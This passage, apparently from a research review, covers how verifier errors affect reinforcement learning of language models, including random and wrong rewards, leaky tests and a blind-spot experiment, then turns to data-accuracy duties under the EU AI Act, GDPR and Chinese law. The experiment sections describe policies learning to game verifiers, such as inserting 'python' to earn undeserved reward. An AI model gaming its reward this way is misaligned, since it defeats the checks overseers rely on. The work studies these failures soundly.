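| Right responses | Gap, perfect verifier | Gap, noisy verifier | Share of signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 45% |
| 40% | 2.04 | 1.44 | 71% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 1.65 | 36% |

Normalization strengthens the signal on questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because the rewards for those questions hardly vary. Verifier errors make those rewards vary more, which removes most of this boost. Normalization also corrects for uniformly compressed rewards, since dividing all the rewards for a question by a hundred also divides $\sigma$ by a hundred.

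False negatives, which are right responses that the verifier rejects, become the main obstacle late in training. Almost all responses are right by then, so most of the remaining variation comes from these rejections. Rad and colleagues calculate that the share of wrong responses eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ without false negatives, but only to $1/t$ with them. Cutting that share to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as long with false negatives, and about three times as long without them.

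### When J reaches zero

If $J$ is zero, right and wrong responses receive the same average reward, so the policy has nothing to learn from. If $J$ is negative, wrong responses receive more reward on average, and training makes the policy worse until it gives only wrong answers. As long as $J$ stays positive, the theory predicts that verifier errors slow training but don't change its final result.

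Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. The verifier ran each program against tests, and the researchers randomly flipped some of its decisions. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of new problems.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
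| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sharp drop in accuracy when $J$ was below zero fits the theory, although Rad and colleagues note that overlong responses, which automatically received no reward, may have contributed to it. The results for positive $J$ are less conclusive because accuracy was still lower with noise at the end of training, and the runs were too short to show whether it would have caught up. Many developers also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the final accuracy depends on $J$, so extra training can't fully make up for a noisy verifier.

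The two verifiers with a $J$ of 0.3 gave different results. The formula for the early signal explains the difference better than the late-training rates of $1/t$ and $1/t^2$, which are the paper's explanation. By those rates, the verifier without false negatives should have done better, but it did worse. At the model's starting accuracy, $J/\sigma$ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. With only false negatives, most right answers go unrewarded, but every reward the model receives is for a right answer.

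### Large gains from wrong rewards

In 2025 Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards ignore the response, so their $J$ is zero and they should not have improved accuracy. When the same team trained the model on reference answers that were supposedly all wrong, it performed within 5 percent of the model trained on correct ones. In the same year, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40 percent of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent without flips.

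The result with flipped rewards mostly fits the theory, since $J$ is still 0.2 at a 40 percent flip rate, and Lv and colleagues found no learning at 50 percent. The starting score of 4.8 percent is also so low that much of the gain may have come from learning to present answers in a format the checker could read. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a 30 percent flip rate, where $J$ is 0.4, so the formula doesn't fully predict how much noise a given model can tolerate.

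The gains from random rewards are harder to explain. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the same rewards. Even for Qwen, the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition. One explanation is that Qwen had memorized test problems. Given the first 60 percent of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of MATH-500, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Another explanation is clipping, which limits how much one training step can change a response's probability. Clipping may reinforce patterns the model already uses, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Other researchers consider this effect too small to explain the gains and point to the strength of the original model. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open.

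### Were the wrong answers really wrong?

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked a sample of 20 reference answers that Shao and colleagues had treated as wrong, and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent expression. There were similar grading faults among Tian and colleagues' rejected solutions.

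They then used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, used a program and a second model to compare these with the supposedly wrong answers, and checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4 percent of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. A final hand check of 100 examples found no remaining mistakes.

After training on the cleaned set of wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct ones. The loss was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two other sets of competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It did slightly better than the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but worse with several. The average loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10 percent to 9.8 at 100 percent.

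Zhu and Kang also tried random reference answers, such as a random whole number up to 1,000. Training with these reduced accuracy to 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's.

The formula for $J$ helps explain why wrong reference answers are so harmful. On a question with a wrong reference, the verifier rejects every right response, so $b=1$ and $J=-a$. The signal is negative if the policy sometimes writes the wrong answer that matches the reference, and zero otherwise. Here the wrong answers were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own earlier mistakes, so it matched them easily, and its average reward was 149 percent higher than with correct reference answers.

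Random numbers did more harm than the model's own mistakes, although by this reasoning they should do less, because the policy rarely matches them. One possible reason is that using the model's mistakes as labels still rewards readable, partly sound solutions, while using random numbers rewards only chance matches. Normalization amplifies these matches, so if only one response in a group of 16 matches, its normalized advantage is about 3.9.

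Algorithms designed to tolerate noise didn't solve the problem. Zhu and Kang tested five variants of GRPO with half the answers wrong, and none improved on the ordinary version by more than 2 points on every benchmark. One variant corrects the rewards using the noise rate, but it failed even with the true rate. It assumes that errors are equally likely on every question, but when reference answers are wrong, all the errors fall on particular questions. Robust DPO had the same weakness when the flipped preferences followed a pattern.

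Zhu and Kang found similar damage from real annotation mistakes. BIRD is a dataset of questions about databases, each paired with a query that should retrieve the answer. They checked 600 of its training examples by hand and corrected 372, or 62 percent. They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions and evaluated them on a corrected test set. Training on the corrected version raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

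### Flips that change every time

Another 2026 study found little damage from moderate noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. The model wrote a group of programs for each problem, and with a fixed probability they inverted every test result in the group. They redrew this noise each time the problem came up. The average score near the end of training stayed within 1 point of the noise-free result at flip rates up to 20 percent, and within about 2 points at 30 percent. At 20 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Later papers cite the finding as a tolerance of up to 15 percent.

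Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size unchanged. With a flip rate of $p$, the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the correct one, so 80 percent of the signal remains when $p$ is 0.1. Flipping individual programs or tests at the same rate did more harm:

| Noise at a rate of 10% | Best score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.900 |
| All results in a group inverted together | 0.891 |
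| All results for one program inverted together | 0.864 |
| Each test result inverted separately | 0.854 |

When all eight programs in a group are correct, a perfect verifier gives them equal rewards, so their advantages are all zero. Inverting the results for the whole group leaves the advantages at zero. Inverting the results for just one program makes it look like the group's only failure, so GRPO pushes the policy strongly away from a correct program. If each program's results are inverted independently at a rate of 10 percent, at least one of the eight is affected 57 percent of the time.

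Noise didn't clearly improve any model in this study. GLM4-9B finished 1.1 points higher with 10 percent of groups inverted than without noise, but its best score during training was half a point lower. Plesner and colleagues don't count such differences as a benefit. They also warn that their noise doesn't represent a verifier that makes the same mistake every time.

### Mistakes that stay the same

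In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied persistent mistakes with an experiment whose main analyses were fixed in advance. Most programming datasets have too few tests to catch every faulty program, and a faulty program that passes the tests once will pass them every time. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 Python problems for 400 steps. Programs had to pass the original tests, about three per problem, in one version of the experiment and a separate set of about a hundred in the other.

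The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new problems, the model trained with them was only 0.20 points worse, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. Of the 2,821 programs that were rewarded under the weaker tests but failed the stronger ones, 47.6 percent turned out to be wrong on inspection. But such programs made up no larger a share at the end of training than at the start, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of faulty programs. These results come from small models and short training runs, so larger models might still learn to exploit weak tests.

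Persistent errors can also ruin training. *Checking the Checkers* describes arithmetic experiments from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) in which the verifier was given deliberate blind spots. When it accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", the policy learned to use the word and its true accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. When it rewarded wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent. A blind spot that worked only half the time didn't cause such damage, because the policy didn't learn to use it.

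### Can the pattern of errors reconcile the results?

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of verifier errors matters more than their rate. They reconcile the main conflict by treating random flips and wrong reference answers as different kinds of noise. Persistence explains only part of the difference, since Zhang's leaky tests were persistent and did almost no measurable harm. It is more useful to ask whether a right response still earns the most reward on each question, and whether the policy can learn a general trick that earns as much.

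| Study | Error | Same every time? | Do right responses earn most? | Effect on accuracy or test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Whole groups inverted, up to 20% | No | Yes, on average | Within 1 point |
| Zhang | Tests accept some faulty programs | Yes | Yes, but some faulty programs tie | 0.2 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | All reference answers wrong | Yes | No, they earn nothing | 8.5 to 10 points lower |
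| *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* | Verifier rewards the word "python" | Yes | They tie with a simple trick | 85 points lower |

When random flips occur less than 50 percent of the time, $J$ is positive on every question. Leaky tests accept nearly all correct programs, so $J$ is rarely negative on any problem. The faulty programs that pass also have little in common that a policy could learn. In the largest group of faulty programs that Zhang examined, all 55 were different. A wrong reference answer makes $J$ zero or negative on that question, even if the average $J$ over the dataset is well above zero.

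The word "python" shows why even knowing $J$ for each question isn't enough to predict how training will go. At first the policy seldom uses the word in a wrong answer, so the false-positive rate is low and $J$ is high. As the policy learns to use it in wrong answers, that rate rises towards 1 and $J$ falls towards zero. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* therefore warns that neither the overall error rate nor $J$ is a reliable predictor.

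This explanation fits the results, but the studies also differ in subject, model size and length of training. No study in the table compared redrawn flips, fixed flips and wrong reference answers on the same questions at equal error rates. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model.

Developers can look for some of these errors before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the undeserved rewards later given on each problem. It can't account for tricks that the policy learns during training, which is one reason Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

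## Laws that require accurate or error-free training data

Some developers will soon be legally required to keep errors out of their data, even errors that do no harm. The most detailed version of this requirement is in Article 10 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. An early draft would have banned all errors. The final wording is less strict, but it doesn't mention label smoothing, random label flips, or errors that a developer finds and chooses to keep.

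### How "free of errors" became "to the best extent possible"

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Article 10(3) covered training data, the validation data developers use to tune a model, and the testing data they use to evaluate it. Its wording on errors then changed several times.

| Version | Wording on errors |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | "free of errors and complete" |
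| Council draft, January 2022 | "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" |
| A later draft | "appropriately vetted for errors" |
| Final Act | The Council's wording, plus "in view of the intended purpose" |

Read literally, the proposal made a single mislabelled X-ray in a million a breach. In its *Presidency compromise text* (2022), the Council of the European Union, where the governments of the member states negotiate, explains the first change by conceding that data sets "can never be completely free of errors". *Preparing for the EU AI Act*, by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the draft with the vetting rule. Under that rule, a provider who checked the labels properly would have complied even if many mistakes remained. The final wording again requires the data itself to be free of errors, but only as far as possible.

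The allowance covers only errors and completeness, not the requirements that the data be relevant and "sufficiently representative". The European Commission's *Article 10*, an official web version of the amended text, has a short summary that omits the allowance and calls for data free of errors. The summary also applies the requirements to all data sets in systems that involve no training, although Article 10(6) applies them only to test data in such systems. The summary isn't binding, but a developer who reads only the summary will think the duty is stricter than it is.

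Article 10 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which are the people or organizations that develop a system, or have one developed, and market it or put it into service under their own name. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in some products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. A classifier that hospitals use to find broken wrists would probably be high-risk. Article 10 doesn't cover most of the models in the experiments described so far, because a research network trained on CIFAR-10 would not be high-risk, nor would most general chatbots.

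Article 10(3) doesn't mention labels, but *Recital 67* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes them in the data that should be as free of errors as possible. Recitals are part of a law's preamble and create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Article 10(2) also requires suitable practices for labelling and cleaning data, so providers can't disclaim responsibility for wrong labels.

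### New dates and unfinished standards

Article 10 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date. Under the new dates, Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, according to the Council's official announcement in *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The Act does not apply directly to machinery, but the Commission can add similar requirements under the separate machinery law.

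Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the European standards committee time to publish standards explaining how providers can comply. These standards could matter more in practice than the article itself. If the Commission finds that a standard accurately reflects the law, it can publish a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers who follow the standard then benefit from a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities start by assuming they have met the legal requirement.

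The draft standard for data quality, prEN 18284, defines ways to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*. It was still in development in July 2026, as was a separate standard on bias, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. A standard for providers' quality management systems had already been published.

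In October 2025, the European standards bodies decided to speed up the work to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. They may skip the final vote if the public consultation goes well (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version, so a comment that the draft fails to address deliberate noise might not affect the first edition.

In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport (2025), the working group's convenor, outlined a draft from June 2025. The draft has a section on annotations, including poisoned and biased ones, but the outline has no heading for noise that a developer adds on purpose. The group had not tried to standardize another part of Article 10, which allowed providers to process sensitive personal data to correct bias. Davenport says one reason was that nobody knew how to standardize phrases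 such as "strictly necessary". The phrase "to the best extent possible" poses much the same problem.

### Can anyone meet the duty, or measure it?

Critics objected to the proposal's wording early on. In *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Liza quotes Fiazza, who wrote of the data requirements that "it is not presently known how to fulfill the bill". Fiazza was writing about medical robots, whose training data can hardly include every rare disease and unusual anatomy. Liza also cites Ebers and colleagues, who considered the requirements impossible to enforce in practice and feared they would hold back innovation.

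Liza also argues that nobody can verify that a data set is complete, because no theory can predict how much data a neural network needs. In unsupervised learning, where people don't label the data, Liza argues that "error" has no clear meaning. A provider could therefore claim almost anything about a data set, and an authority would have no principled way to check.

The final wording addresses the complaint that perfection is impossible. It also weakens the argument about quantity, because Article 10 requires only "an assessment" of how much data a system needs. A provider can make a reasonable, though not conclusive, assessment by training on a quarter, half and all of the data and checking whether performance is still rising.

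If experts agree on the right answers, checking a random sample of labels is enough to estimate the error rate. For example, if radiologists recheck 400 randomly chosen X-ray labels and find 8 mistakes, the estimated error rate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 4 percent. Proving that there are no errors is much harder, since even a random sample of 300 labels with no mistakes is compatible with an error rate of 1 percent.

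Liza's objection is stronger for the text used to pretrain language models. A false statement on a web page could count as an error or as an accurate record of what someone wrote. It is also unclear how much of the training data Article 10 covers when a company builds a hiring tool on another company's language model. The tool's developer can check its own fine-tuning examples but may have no access to the pretraining text.

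Even when a provider can measure its error rate, the Act doesn't specify how much effort is enough. A provider with 2 percent wrong labels could probably reach 1 percent by paying for another round of checks, and 0.5 percent by paying for more. The Act's word "possible" could mean technically possible or possible at a reasonable cost. The second reading is more sensible, because under the first a provider could never stop checking.

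### Accuracy under the GDPR and Chinese law

Two older rules also require accurate data, but they protect different things.

| Rule | Applies to | Duty | In application |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | High-risk AI systems | Data as free of errors as possible | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 5 | Most uses of personal data | Keep data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data | Since May 2018 |
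| China's Interim Measures on generative AI, Article 7 | Generative AI services offered to the public | Take effective measures to make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse | Since August 2023 |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, protects the people whom the data describe. A hospital's record that a named patient has a broken wrist is inaccurate if the wrist is healthy, even if a model trained on the record works perfectly. The patient can demand a correction. Like the AI Act, the GDPR takes the data's purpose into account when judging accuracy, but it contains no exception for errors that leave a model's performance unchanged. Providers can avoid the problem by using truly anonymous data, which the GDPR doesn't cover.

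When training data concern identifiable people, both laws can apply to the same wrong label. Liza asks whether a provider who breaks both would face two penalties, and argues that this uncertainty could discourage investment.

China's rule softened during drafting, much as Article 10 did. The April 2023 draft required providers to ensure that training data were truthful and accurate, whereas the final version from July requires them to take effective measures to make the data more truthful and accurate. Providers who use human annotators must also write clear labelling rules, train the annotators and check samples of their work, duties that are easier to verify than the absence of errors.

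Truthful training data requires more than correct labels. Much of the 4chan text that Li and colleagues used in pretraining is neither true nor objective. The developer of a public chatbot in China could hardly argue that adding such text makes the training data more truthful, even if it makes the finished model easier to steer.

### Deliberate noise under Article 10

Suppose a provider trains a classifier on 50,000 wrist X-rays, each labelled "broken" or "healthy", and uses label smoothing with a strength of 0.1. Smoothing changes the targets used to compute the loss, but not the stored labels. Article 10(3) sets a standard for data sets, so the natural reading is that smoothing adds no error to the data. This is an interpretation, since the Act doesn't mention smoothing. The provider should also document the choice, because Article 10(2) requires data governance to cover "the relevant design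 choices", which may well include smoothing.

The provider could also compute the soft labels in advance and save them in a file. Training would be the same, so it would be strange if the law allowed one method and not the other. The provider can avoid this question by keeping the original labels next to the soft ones. Soft labels that record how annotators voted are even easier to defend, because they describe actual disagreement.

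Even when smoothing complies with Article 10, it could in some uses undermine the effective human oversight that high-risk systems must also allow. Xia and colleagues found that smoothed models tend to be highly confident in more of their mistakes, so doctors who review only the X-rays on which the model has low confidence could miss more of them.

It is harder to say whether random label flips comply with the Act. If the training program flips each label with a probability of 5 percent at every step, the average loss is the same as with the smoothing above, but the model learns from wrong labels at some steps. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which, read literally, includes the flipped labels. The qualifier "to the best extent possible" doesn't help the provider either, because the program could easily avoid these errors by not flipping labels.

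Article 10 is better read as covering the data sets a provider collects, prepares and keeps, not the temporary values a program computes from them. Under Recital 67, good data should help a system perform "as intended and safely", and label flips that improve performance serve this aim. It would also be odd to allow label smoothing but ban a label-flipping algorithm with the same average loss. But no authority has had to decide the question, since the duty doesn't apply yet.

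Under Recital 67, the duty to avoid errors "should not affect the use of privacy-preserving techniques". With one such technique, randomized response, a hospital could flip each diagnosis with a probability of 25 percent before sharing it, so that no single record reveals for certain whether a patient's wrist was broken. This shows that lawmakers accepted some deliberate errors, but they named only privacy, which could mean that noise added for other reasons is not protected.

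The exception also fits poorly with the evidence on accuracy. It protects fixed flips, which usually make a model worse, but doesn't mention flips redrawn at every training step, which sometimes make it better. A provider who wants to use redrawn flips should keep the correct labels, record the flip rate and train a second model without flips, to show that the noise helps with the intended use.

### Known mistakes left in place

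Suppose an audit finds 300 wrong labels among the 50,000 X-rays. The provider trains a model without those X-rays, gets the same test accuracy, and leaves the labels uncorrected. This decision is the hardest to defend, because correcting 300 known labels is clearly possible and Article 10 contains no exception for errors that have no measurable effect.

The provider's best argument would be that the data only need to be free of errors "in view of the intended purpose". This could justify a wrong entry for the brand of the X-ray machine if the system doesn't use it, but it is a weak defense of a wrong fracture label in a system designed to find fractures. Unchanged overall accuracy is also poor evidence that the errors are harmless. If most of the errors concern small children, who make up 2 percent of the test set, the model could get much worse for them without a visible change in overall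 accuracy.

A provider may instead know the error rate but not which labels are wrong. A rate of 2 percent means about 1,000 wrong labels among the 50,000, and finding them all would require experts to recheck every X-ray. An algorithm might flag 2,000 suspicious labels, half of them correct. Deleting the flagged X-rays would remove 1,000 errors, but also 1,000 correctly labelled and probably unusual cases, which could make the data less representative. Sending the flagged X-rays to a radiologist meets both requirements better. Until that review is complete, keeping those X-rays and their labels may be closer to what Article 10 requires than deleting them.

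### Should the law regulate data or performance?

The case for regulating performance is that data errors affect the public only through what a system does. The number of errors is a poor guide to that effect because their pattern often matters more, and a general duty to reduce errors gives a provider an incentive to fix whichever mistakes are cheapest to find. A performance rule would let the provider spend the same money on more data, better training or a larger test set. It would also allow helpful noise without a debate over what counts as a data set.

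But a performance test can only detect the failures it was designed to find. Dubiński and colleagues' recipe model passed general tests, but anyone who sorted its training data by topic would have seen the problem with the fish recipes. Tests can also miss problems that affect small groups. If a test set of 1,000 patients includes only 20 with a rare bone disease and the model is right about 16 of them, its accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent. That range is too wide to show whether there is a problem, but inspecting the training labels might reveal one, for example if one inexperienced annotator labelled all such cases.

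A performance rule also needs a measure and a threshold, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. The AI Act leaves much of the choice of measures and thresholds to providers. They must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, state the accuracy in the instructions for use, and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. The Council of the European Union acknowledged in 2022 that some requirements, such as those for accuracy and robustness, could conflict.

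The Act therefore sensibly regulates both data and performance, but the general duty to minimize errors is probably the least useful part of the data rules. Performance tests handle isolated random mistakes fairly well. Inspecting the data is most valuable for finding patterns, and Article 10(2) already requires providers to look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The data standard will fit the experimental evidence better if it emphasizes that search more than the total number of errors.

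### Why test data need a stricter standard

A performance rule works only if the test labels are right. Wrong training labels can partly cancel out when a model learns from many similar examples, but wrong test labels distort the measurement itself. With two classes, a true accuracy of $A$ and random errors in a share $e$ of the test labels, the measured accuracy is on average

$$A(1-e)+(1-A)e$$

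The first term counts correct predictions with correct labels, and the second counts wrong predictions that match a wrong label. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 95 percent of the time scores 90.5 percent, and a perfect model scores 95 percent. A larger test set with the same label error rate gives the same wrong figure with more apparent precision.

If the errors are random and their rate is known, the provider can solve the formula for $A$ and correct the score. This doesn't work for patterned errors, which can favour a model that has learned the same mistakes, as in the benchmark audits.

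Article 10(3) sets the same standard for training, validation and testing data, but other parts of the Act support a stricter approach to testing. The Act defines testing data as data used to evaluate a system independently and confirm its expected performance before it goes on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*. Systems that involve no training must still meet the requirements for test data. The draft data standard that Davenport outlined also calls for "semantic independence of testing data", which presumably means that test cases should differ from training cases in substance. For example, two X-rays of the same wrist taken a minute apart are not independent evidence, even though they are separate files.

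A stricter standard for test data is also affordable. Having three radiologists read each of the 50,000 training X-rays would take 150,000 readings, while a test set of 2,000 would take only 6,000. If "to the best extent possible" in Article 10(3) depends on reasonable cost, the article already requires providers to check the test set more carefully than the training set. Providers should take similar care with validation data when they use it for temperature scaling, which also depends on correct labels.
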